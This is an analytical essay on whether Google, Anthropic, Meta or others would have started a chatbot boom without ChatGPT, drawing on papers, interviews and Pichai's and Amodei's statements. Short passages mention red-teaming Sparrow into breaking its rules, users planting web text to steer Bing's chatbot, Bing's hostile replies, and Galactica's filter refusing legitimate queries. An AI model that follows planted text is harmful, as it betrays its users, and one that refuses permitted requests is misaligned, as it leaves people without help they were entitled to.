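Without ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft might have released their products later than planned. Software is often late, and ChatGPT's success gave both companies an unusually strong reason to be on time. OpenAI had advised more training, which suggests that Microsoft released the new Bing before it was ready. With no Bard to beat, Microsoft might have taken that advice. But OpenAI released its own more thoroughly trained GPT-4 only five weeks after the Bing preview began, so if Microsoft had waited for that version, it could still have released the new Bing in March or April.

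It is unclear whether ChatGPT sped up or delayed the release of GPT-4. ChatGPT supplied useful training data and made OpenAI's competitors hurry, both of which would favour an earlier release. But it also used up chips and staff time, which could have delayed it. In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that it was giving users a bad experience. Before ChatGPT launched, the plan was already to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and the March release roughly fits that plan.

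OpenAI might have waited longer for safety's sake, but that fits badly with its leaders' thinking. According to Roose's column, some of them were already afraid in November that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, that fear would have lasted all winter and could have led to a launch in January just as easily as it did in November. A delay of a month or two seems quite plausible, but waiting a year would have meant giving up revenue that Microsoft was asking for.

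A stronger objection is that people would have taken up these products more slowly. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, whereas the new Bing had a waiting list. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, the Journal reported that Bing's chatbot had not become as popular as ChatGPT. But Bing's lower popularity is weak evidence about a world without ChatGPT, because Bing had to compete with a chatbot that people were already using.

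Bing might not have offered much of a chatbot, either. Ribas says some of his team wanted to keep the ordinary results page and add an AI-written answer, while others wanted to replace searching with conversation. The designers eventually let users switch between the two. Ribas does not say when the team settled on this. If it was after November, ChatGPT's popularity may have helped the people who wanted conversation. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft could have launched a better search page that people didn't see as a new kind of product.

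Without ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot, Sydney, could have been many people's first experience of a modern chatbot. In 2016 Microsoft had taken a chatbot off Twitter in less than 24 hours after it began posting abuse, and Meta later withdrew Galactica after three days. In February 2023 Microsoft kept Sydney running and shortened its conversations. By then ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product, and Microsoft might not have kept Sydney running without that evidence. The publicity might equally have attracted users.

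OpenAI's own GPT-4 chatbots would have faced a shortage of chips. In late January Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. ChatGPT was then using an older model. GPT-4 was larger, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune, and a larger model generally needs more computing for each reply, so the same chips would have served fewer people. OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March, but only for $20-a-month subscribers.

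A subscription-only product would probably have taken much longer than two months to reach tens of millions of people. But OpenAI could have offered a smaller model for free alongside a paid GPT-4, and the chatbot it had shelved in the autumn would have been suitable.

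## Google and Anthropic had chatbots and held them back

If OpenAI had offered no public chatbot in 2023, the most likely replacements would have come from Google and Anthropic. Google had been publishing research on general-purpose chatbots since January 2020, and Anthropic had a working assistant by spring 2022, but by that November neither company had made one available to everyone. How long the public would have waited depends on why the companies were holding back. They could have waited years if they wanted their chatbots to stop making things up first, or launched within weeks of a rival if they were waiting for another company to go first.

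### Google's chatbots, from Meena to LaMDA

Google's first general-purpose chatbot was Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes a test in which crowd workers chatted with Meena about anything they liked and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The test included specificity because dull replies can still make sense. A program that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two scores, 23 points more than the existing chatbots in the comparison and 7 points less than people talking to each other.

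Google published Meena's results 34 months before ChatGPT launched, but it did not let outsiders try the chatbot. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited safety and bias as the reasons for not offering a demo, but said Google might release the trained model "in the coming months" to help other researchers. Meena's scores measured conversation more than knowledge, and Adiwardana and Luong left factual accuracy for later work.

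Google took up that problem with LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described two years later in *LaMDA* (2022). It had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and its initial training took nearly 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. The team then trained it further on crowd workers' ratings. For each message, LaMDA wrote several possible replies, discarded those it predicted raters would find unsafe, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to seem.

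A further stage checked facts using a search tool. When a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the basic model drafted a reply crediting her with inspiring Joan Miró, though his career was largely over before her first solo exhibition. The searches turned up no support for the claim, so the checking stage replaced it with a remark about her Japanese flower arranging and a link to the source.

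With all this in place, raters found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, but known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. Crowd workers with access to the same search tools did far better. In one trial, LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, and about 30% of its replies contained facts the team could not trace to a known source. The team also warned that most of its testers could find common safety problems but not rare ones, and called LaMDA a recipe for eventual products rather than a final version.

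LaMDA could hold a conversation by January 2022. But Google's main business is answering questions, and LaMDA's error rate would have been hard to defend next to Google's search results.

### The AI Test Kitchen and Sparrow

Google first let the public try LaMDA through an app, the AI Test Kitchen. According to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*, the company announced the app in May 2022 together with a second version of LaMDA. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reports that small groups of users in the United States got access first, on 25 August. Everyone else could join a waiting list.

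Even those who got in could not ask LaMDA for whatever they wanted, such as an essay, code or advice. 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* lists three demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to imagine exploring it. Another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and the third was for talking about dogs.

In October 2022 Google began a gradual rollout in New Zealand, writing that it felt "a great responsibility to get this right" (Google, 2022). It was therefore slowly widening access in the weeks before ChatGPT launched. If this programme had continued undisturbed, Google would probably have added more users and demonstrations some time before it opened a chat page to everyone.

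Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a second chatbot, Sparrow, which DeepMind presented on 22 September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built Sparrow by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with RLHF. Raters chose the best of several replies, some of which came with evidence from a Google search. In separate conversations, raters tried to get Sparrow to break a specific rule, such as not making threats. DeepMind trained reward models on both kinds of data and used them to adjust Sparrow. When replying, Sparrow also used the reward models to pick one of eight answers it had written.

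When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer, raters found the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the model DeepMind started from. Some of the researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% of the factual answers true or mostly true. They warned that anyone looking for mistakes would find them easily. Training had not helped with several kinds of rule, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice, and the researchers thought the rules needed much more work before real use.

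DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented the chatbot Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind hadn't released it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He answered "We're not close to there" when asked what products it might suit.

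An 8% failure rate would have mattered at ChatGPT's scale. If a million people had used Sparrow and 1% of them had tried once to make it misbehave, they would have had 800 failures to post online. OpenAI faced the same risk and launched anyway. It may not have had the more accurate chatbot, since Ilya Sutskever had accepted only about half of ChatGPT's answers to his hard questions the night before the launch. No common test compared the systems, so the difference in quality could have been large or small, but the companies clearly differed in what they were willing to release to the public.

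Sparrow is also evidence against Oliver Habryka's argument that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system. DeepMind had one by September 2022, on a large model with a working search tool. But it had no product, and Irving would not describe any plan to make one.

### What Pichai has said since

NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying at a Salesforce conference in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". This is the most direct statement from any rival that ChatGPT was replaceable. A few months after November 2022 would be roughly spring 2023.

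But Pichai also said that Google's chatbot had not yet reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He said it still had many problems, and he thought releasing it then would have been very risky. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, he argued that Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI did. He recalled being excited when ChatGPT came out, because he knew "the window had shifted".

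That last remark is hard to reconcile with the first. Pichai seems to have meant that the public would now accept an imperfect chatbot, even from Google. If ChatGPT caused that change, Google would still have been working to its old standard without it, and a launch within a few months is harder to believe. The phrase "in a different world" could mean a world without ChatGPT, or just one in which Google had moved a little faster. Neither outlet quotes Pichai giving a planned launch date.

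He discussed this again in April 2026, on a podcast with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that Google's chatbot had not had enough RLHF and still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. He also said that Google's quality standards, particularly for products connected with search, had prevented an earlier launch. To show how advanced the system already was, he mentioned Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA had become sentient. That episode shows that LaMDA could talk convincingly, but not whether what it said was true.

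The point about RLHF is the best supported part of Pichai's account. Glaese and colleagues noted that LaMDA relied on supervised learning and ranking rather than reinforcement learning in September 2022, before Google had a reason to make excuses for its late start. Their paper also suggests that Google could have fixed the problem fairly quickly, because DeepMind, another Alphabet laboratory, had already built what LaMDA was missing. However, DeepMind and Google's own research division were separate organisations until Pichai combined them after ChatGPT's launch. Without ChatGPT, DeepMind's expertise might have taken longer to reach Google's researchers.

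Google's papers and its researchers' comments from 2020 to 2022 likewise confirm that false answers, bias and safety were worries at the time. The reasons to do with reputation and search rest on what Pichai said years later, although a company would be unlikely to discuss its reputation in a research paper. Those reasons are plausible, because a wrong answer from Google might make people doubt its search results too, while they might overlook one from a start-up's research preview.

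Google may also have held back its chatbot to protect its advertising revenue, since people have less reason to look at the ads next to search results if a chatbot answers their question. A better chatbot would have threatened that revenue more, so the worry would not have faded as the model improved. If advertising was an important reason for the delay, a few months is probably too short an estimate of how long it would have lasted. Pichai's public remarks can't show how much advertising mattered, because he would be unlikely to volunteer a commercial motive.

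### Bard as a test of the claim

Google released Bard in March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT. By then it was treating ChatGPT as an emergency, with a "code red" and teams moved from other work. Google would presumably have taken longer without that pressure, so Bard's release date doesn't confirm Pichai's claim of a few months, even though it matches.

Bard's quality is more informative than its release date. According to the Free Press Journal, critics found it inaccurate and rushed. In an April 2023 interview on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Pichai agreed that Bard was making things up, called this expected, and said that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem" (Fordyce and Murray, 2023, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*). Google had added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

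So Google released a chatbot that still gave false answers, the best-known fault of the ones it had held back. It may well have fixed other problems over the winter, including some that mattered for safety. But if false answers were a reason to wait in 2022, they were still a reason in March 2023. The most likely explanation for the release is that Google by then had more to lose by not having a chatbot. This supports the view that ChatGPT ended a period of restraint, at least at Google.

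Google would not necessarily have waited indefinitely. If OpenAI had only delayed its chatbot until GPT-4, Google would have been alarmed a little later, by the new Bing in February 2023 or by GPT-4 in March. If Google had then taken the same four months to respond, Bard would have launched in June or July. Bing had a waiting list and might have caused less alarm than ChatGPT did, but it directly challenged Google's main business, and Microsoft could afford to keep competing.

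If neither product had appeared, Google would have followed its own timetable. In January 2020 it said it might release Meena's model within months, but its first public test of LaMDA came 31 months later, with a waiting list and a demonstration about dogs. Given that record, Google would probably have run a wider test in 2023. A free chatbot open to the public seems unlikely by spring 2023 and more plausible in late 2023 or 2024, though this is a guess based on one company's habits.

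### Why Anthropic withheld Claude

Anthropic also had an AI assistant before ChatGPT launched. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained with RLHF and kept improving with new human feedback roughly every week. The training raised its scores on almost all the language tests Anthropic tried and was compatible with specialised skills such as writing Python code.

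*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, explains how the company had gathered the feedback. Crowd workers compared two replies to the same prompt and chose the more helpful one. To collect data on harmlessness, workers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and then, as Glaese and colleagues noted, picked the worse reply. This is much the same process that produced ChatGPT, so Anthropic had the method and had been using it for months.

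Anthropic first publicly explained why it had held back its chatbot in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far from the "public state of the art". Anthropic also warned that rapid progress could start races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI systems, and said that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology.

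Anthropic explained Claude's release by pointing to other companies' products. It wrote that by early 2023 the public could use something closer to Claude, so releasing it would change less. It did not cite a test that Claude had failed in 2022 and since passed. Someone who discussed the policy with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in October 2022 later recalled the same idea, that the company would build leading models but let others release first. A person who joined Anthropic afterwards remembered a much vaguer policy, so it may never have been a firm rule.

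Amodei gave a fuller account in February 2026 on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT and did not release it because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to release a chatbot once another company had done so. He thought the world had "gained a few months" from the wait, and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

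Amodei's few months are his estimate of how much earlier the race would have begun if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer or autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT. They aren't comparable to Pichai's few months, and they don't directly show how long Anthropic would have waited if ChatGPT had never launched. Amodei's account does imply that he thought Claude could have set off the boom by itself, though he is hardly a neutral judge. If he is right, the boom required a good chatbot, but not OpenAI's in particular.

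NDTV dates the launch of Claude to March 2023. Anthropic offered it by invitation, in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-4. Even after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic had decided to compete, Anthropic did not make its first release free and open to everyone. Without ChatGPT, it would have had less reason to do so. Although Claude was a strong substitute for the technology behind ChatGPT, it was a weaker substitute for ChatGPT's public launch.

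### Money, rivals and the end of restraint

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is limited evidence of firm resolve, because at the time it probably looked like giving up a modest product. Almost nobody knew then what a popular chatbot would be worth, and OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to draw tens of thousands of users. Anthropic stopped holding Claude back within a few months of that value becoming clear. Amodei's argument that the wait was expensive carries some weight, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats the lost revenue as evidence that the company meant what it said, but Amodei was judging the cost with four years' hindsight.

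This suggests that Anthropic would have given way to a strong enough commercial temptation. But without ChatGPT, nobody would have seen a chatbot gain a hundred million users, so the temptation would have stayed weak and Anthropic's restraint could have lasted a long time.

A shortage of money might have led Anthropic to release Claude anyway. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled that Claude had a limited public deployment about two months after FTX went bankrupt and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic. The commenter called FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, Anthropic's biggest funder, and others in the thread put Google's investment at $300 million. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so the deployment would have been in about January 2023. The commenter was working from memory, but the dates fit Anthropic's statement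 on 8 March that it had already begun deploying Claude.

FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT launched, so it is hard to tell which event changed Anthropic's mind about releasing Claude. Without ChatGPT, Anthropic would still have entered 2023 with a good chatbot, an expensive research programme and no prospect of more money from FTX. It might have released Claude to the public to show investors that it could earn revenue, or it might only have shown them Claude in private or sold it to a few businesses.

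Anthropic's essay does not discuss these pressures. In *Anthropic*, a critical set of notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it never considered the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to accelerate. That is a fair criticism of the essay as a guide to what the company would have done. A company can sincerely plan to wait and still abandon the plan when money runs low, and the people committed to it may not know in advance when that will happen.

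Pichai and Amodei both look better if they had the technology first and held back for good reasons than if they failed to see what people wanted. Papers from 2020 to 2022 confirm their claims about the technology. Evidence from the same period gives some support to their claims about motive, but it is stronger for Google than for Anthropic, which explained its decision publicly after ChatGPT launched. There is almost no evidence beyond the two leaders' word for what their companies would have done next without ChatGPT.

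Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to go first, and Google was waiting for a better product or a more forgiving public. Had OpenAI not launched ChatGPT, both could have kept waiting for some time. This weakens the argument that a replacement was likely because there were several candidates. If Anthropic's policy was to come second, it adds little to the chance of an early first launch. It would have had more effect on the pace after that launch, because any release by Google or another company would have freed it to release Claude soon afterwards.

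Competition might still have led Google or Anthropic to release a chatbot. A rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI rush to launch ChatGPT. Two LaMDA researchers had already left Google to found Character.AI, which ran a public chatbot. A Google executive who heard that Anthropic needed revenue might have reacted much as OpenAI's leaders did.

### What internal documents would show

Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's internal documents public. Equivalent documents from Google and Anthropic could settle much of this question. The most useful document would be a Google launch plan for a LaMDA chatbot from before 30 November 2022. If the plan included a spring 2023 launch date, a named product team and chips set aside to serve the public, Pichai's estimate of a few months would be solid. A plan that only added demonstrations to the AI Test Kitchen would count heavily against his estimate.

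Records of Google's launch reviews would show what standard the chatbot had to meet. If that standard included a numerical limit on false or unsafe answers, one could estimate from LaMDA's rate of improvement when it would have met the limit, and check whether Bard met it in March 2023 or Google had dropped it. Any forecast of lost advertising revenue in the same files would help show whether quality was the real obstacle.

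For Anthropic, the important documents are its notes on the decision to withhold Claude in 2022 and its investor presentations from before and after FTX's collapse. The notes would show whether fear of a race was the main reason at the time or one of several, including limited computing power and a small staff. A mid-November presentation in which Anthropic promised a Claude product in 2023 would be especially valuable, because Anthropic would have written it after losing FTX's money but before ChatGPT launched.

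## Why earlier public chatbots did not become mass products

Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots from the general public through 2022, but people could already use language models from other companies. Meta opened a general chatbot in August and a science model in November, Character.AI opened a chat site in September, and OpenAI sold access to models very similar to the one behind ChatGPT. None of these drew an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's. Putting a language model online was therefore not enough to create a mass product, and a replacement for ChatGPT would have needed something these products lacked.

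### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes how Meta further trained OPT-175B, its language model with about as many parameters as GPT-3, on public collections of conversations, questions and answers. For each message, the chatbot decided whether to search the web or look up stored information about the user, then used what it found to write a reply.

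This training helped a good deal. In one test, crowdworkers chose tasks and asked several models for help. OPT-175B, shown a few examples of what to do, gave a good response 43% of the time. BlenderBot 3 did so 65% of the time, which still left about a third of its responses unsatisfactory.

The website was free but open only to adults in the United States. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment only and might make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise not to provoke it. Meta ran only a small advertising campaign, so it was not trying very hard to reach a mass audience.

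People tried BlenderBot 3 and mostly did not come back. Meta collected 70,000 conversations in the first four days. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share by 17 November. If both figures count the same kind of conversation, the average fell from about 17,500 a day in the first four days to about 1,600 a day afterwards. Even if every shared conversation came from a different person, the total for those 15 weeks would be less than a quarter of the million users that ChatGPT gained in five days.

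Press coverage of Meta's chatbot was mostly about its offensive remarks. Fortune (2022) reported that it had repeated stereotypes about Jews and given conflicting opinions of Donald Trump. In ABC 17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, advised people not to take such systems seriously. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the responses painful to see but kept the website open.

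These remarks made up a small share of BlenderBot 3's messages. Users flagged about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, although paid raters who checked a sample put the figure at 1.1%. At the raters' rate, about 30,000 of the chatbot's 2.76 million messages in the shared conversations would be inappropriate, and a journalist needs only a few for a story. Many users were also trying to get such remarks. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because an automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

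Earlier chatbots probably lost more users by being dull than by being offensive. A reviewer for Inverse wrote that BlenderBot 3 "wasn’t the most exciting conversationalist I’ve ever met". The chatbot changed the subject whenever a filter flagged the user's message or the planned reply as possibly unsafe, and Meta AI acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could make it less engaging. Most people also don't need a website for small talk, even though BlenderBot 3 could keep up a conversation. Raters judged 83% of its messages good, compared with 66% of the messages that people sent it.

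Meta also compared BlenderBot 3 with text-davinci-002, one of the GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers. Raters read both models' answers to questions about recent news. They judged BlenderBot's answer more up to date 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time, and saw no real difference in how true or interesting the answers were. They thought text-davinci-002's answer made more sense 57% of the time.

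The subject of the comparison favoured BlenderBot, which could search the web while text-davinci-002 could not. The comparison also left out coding, essays and most other things people later used ChatGPT for. It does show that up-to-date knowledge was not what made a chatbot popular, since ChatGPT knew almost nothing about events after 2021.

### Character.AI and Galactica

Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former LaMDA researchers, opened a free public beta in September 2022. Its users talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people, and can create their own characters. The company trained its own language model and did not publish its size.

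The Washington Post reported in October 2022 that Character.AI had logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks. If an interaction means one message, BlenderBot 3 was about as busy, so this figure does not show unusual demand. Character.AI's continued growth in 2023 is better evidence. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free by then, so many Character.AI users evidently wanted something ChatGPT did not offer. But ChatGPT had also made chatbots famous, and some of those users would probably never have heard of Character.AI without it.

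Meta's Galactica was more a writing tool for scientists than a chatbot. It had 120 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on a selected collection of scientific text that included 48 million papers. It was a strong model in its field for its time. *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which was more than four times as large.

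Meta put a demo of its Galactica language model online in mid-November 2022 and advertised it for summarising research, solving mathematics problems and writing encyclopaedia articles. Scientists soon found that it wrote convincing nonsense. The computer scientist Michael Black, quoted in Silicon Republic, warned that its text would be "realistic but wrong or biased" and would slip into real scientific submissions. The demo also refused some legitimate requests. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, a content filter blocked queries about racism and AIDS.

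Meta paused the demo on 17 November, three days after announcing it. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the notice, in which Meta still offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them.

ChatGPT came out two weeks later and, as VentureBeat pointed out a year afterwards, it too gave confident answers that sounded true and were not, but this did little to slow its growth. OpenAI had admitted the problem in its launch post, but Meta had also warned users about BlenderBot 3, so candour alone does not explain the difference. The intended use probably matters more. A scientist cannot use a literature summary with invented references, whereas someone who asks for a poem or a biscuit recipe can see at once whether the result is any good.

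### What ChatGPT combined

OpenAI's models for developers resembled ChatGPT more closely than any of these products did. By March 2022 developers could use text-davinci-002, from the same GPT-3.5 family as ChatGPT's original model, and pay by the amount of text. Account holders could also type requests into a web page without writing code. One person who experimented with GPT-3 in the month before ChatGPT launched found the two interfaces about equally convenient. Some companies had built products on OpenAI's models, including the writing tool Jasper, which had a far smaller audience than ChatGPT.

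The table compares the five products as they stood in 2022.

| | BlenderBot 3 | Character.AI | Galactica | text-davinci-002 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT-175B, about the size of GPT-3 | Company's own, size unpublished | 120 billion parameters, strong in science | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Training for dialogue | Example conversations and user feedback | Probably role-play dialogue | Little or none | Follows instructions, not tuned for chat | Example conversations and RLHF |
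| Main use | Small talk and news | Entertainment | Scientific writing | Almost any writing task, with a well-worded request | Almost any writing task, in ordinary conversation |
| Price | Free | Free | Free | Paid by amount of text | Free |
| Access | Adults in the United States | Public beta | Public demo for three days | Developer account | Open sign-up |
| Offensive output | Filter that changes the subject | Content filter | Filter that blocks some topics | Some training, with further filtering up to developers | Trained to decline, plus a filter |

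Only ChatGPT combined a strong general model, training for conversation, a wide range of uses and a free web page. According to Kahn, people used it in the first 24 hours to debug code, write a *Seinfeld* script, answer medical questions and do their homework. Many of these results were easy to show to other people, and each one gave them an idea of what to ask.

A free web page was not enough to make a chatbot a mass product, because BlenderBot 3 had one. A strong general model was not enough either, because text-davinci-002 had been on sale for eight months before ChatGPT launched. It is much harder to say which of ChatGPT's advantages mattered most, since it differed from every earlier product in several ways at once.

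### Whether RLHF made the difference

The reason earlier chatbots did not become mass products affects how many companies could have replaced ChatGPT. In early 2023, many companies could have built a chat page, and several had large models, but few had working systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF, and he and Oliver Habryka argued in the comments about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explained.

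Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, arguing that it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that their makers could not stop them from saying controversial things. The alternative to RLHF was supervised training, in which the model only imitates good conversations, but Habryka expected that good examples would take a lot of work to produce and that the resulting chatbot would be harder to control.

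Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He believed it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it much easier to try, at a time when most people underestimated language models. He also pointed out that the underlying model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which undermines Habryka's claim that RLHF was almost the only change.

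Two OpenAI models offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on human-written examples and on the model's own outputs that reviewers had rated most highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. A developer who had worked with the models most days for a year agreed, saying that for their purposes the large improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and that the step to text-davinci-003 was "decidedly less clear".

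The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Some of the improvement in text-davinci-003 may therefore have come from newer data, in which case RLHF contributed even less. One user, though, found test conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue on the day it came out, which is evidence against the idea that people only wanted a more convenient page. But ChatGPT had both RLHF and new conversational data, and this user's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

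A better argument for Habryka's side is that a chatbot's worst answers may matter more than its average quality. Another participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about the worst thing it might say to someone trying to provoke it. Two models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tasks could differ greatly in how they respond to provocation, and one of them might be impossible to sell.

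Habryka cited Bing's hostile chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF. He called it economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. However, it is uncertain how Microsoft trained the chatbot. It also often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, although neither had gone through full RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly, so the chatbot is poor evidence of what supervised training can achieve. Bing's chatbot could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it. ChatGPT did not have this weakness because it could not search the web. Microsoft also kept Bing's chatbot running, so "unviable" was too strong.

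Later work at Meta suggests that a rival could have done without OpenAI's particular algorithm, but would still have needed a great deal of human feedback and a way to learn from it. Xu and colleagues used ratings from users and paid raters to train a reward model, as in RLHF. They then trained BlenderBot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, without the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Raters judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, compared with 85.3% before. It also gave safer responses to difficult messages.

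Christiano's explanation fits what is known about why people liked ChatGPT. The largest improvement in quality seems to have come before full RLHF, and the range of uses depended mainly on the underlying model. Habryka's argument better explains which companies would have dared to launch. Sundar Pichai's later remark that Google's chatbot hadn't received enough RLHF supports this.

### How likely a substitute was to cause a similar shock

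To have an effect similar to ChatGPT's, another chatbot would have needed a model about as good as GPT-3.5, training for conversation, a wide range of uses and free access. Claude came close to meeting all of these conditions except access. The shelved OpenAI chatbot met them all, and launching it later would only have delayed the effect. Google's public version of LaMDA, which was limited to three demonstrations, met very few of them.

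If a company had released such a chatbot in 2023, it would more likely than not have attracted tens of millions of users within a year. ChatGPT spread with little marketing, and people kept finding new uses for it. But this estimate is based mostly on that one success, and OpenAI's own testers had not known what to do with ChatGPT.

A popular chatbot would not necessarily have alarmed other companies, either. Without ChatGPT, Character.AI might have kept growing and become the best-known chatbot of 2023, but Google executives could have regarded it as a game because its users talked to fictional characters. ChatGPT answered questions that people would otherwise have typed into a search engine, and wrote code and documents that companies pay employees to produce. A substitute that did only one of these things might have attracted as many users but alarmed fewer companies.

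The public's reaction to Galactica could also have discouraged a launch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained about it, according to The Conversation. He later linked the reaction to Meta's decision to restrict access to LLaMA, a language model released in February 2023, VentureBeat reported. It seems to have made Meta more cautious for at least a few months, even after ChatGPT had succeeded.

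In reality, ChatGPT replaced Galactica within two weeks as the example people had in mind. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, Galactica would have been the most recent public launch by a large company for executives considering a chatbot that winter. At Google, where people were already worried about false answers, it would have greatly strengthened the case for further delay.

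## Investment before and after the launch

On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. The two companies had been negotiating for months, so Microsoft might have invested much of that money without the launch, even though the deal is the most obvious candidate for investment that the launch caused. Some start-ups had also raised large sums in autumn 2022, and some technology companies were already planning to spend more on AI.

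### Microsoft's $10 billion

Quartz lists two earlier Microsoft investments in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. GeekWire reports that Microsoft did not disclose the second until January 2023. The public therefore knew of only $1 billion before the announcement, which made the jump to $10 billion look more sudden than it was.

It is not entirely clear when Microsoft began to consider the third instalment. In its report on Satya Nadella's testimony, GeekWire writes that in April 2022, when he sent his email about IBM, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. In an earlier article on the court filings, GeekWire dates the start of negotiations to that summer. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft discussed the idea internally before it approached OpenAI.

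By October the talks were public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relays reports by The Information and The Wall Street Journal, which did not know the amount or the valuation. On 10 January, Bass wrote in *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google’s dominance* (2023) that the discussions had lasted months. She also cited a report by the news site Semafor that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. Bass does not say when OpenAI sent the documents, and if it did so in December, they could already reflect ChatGPT's success.

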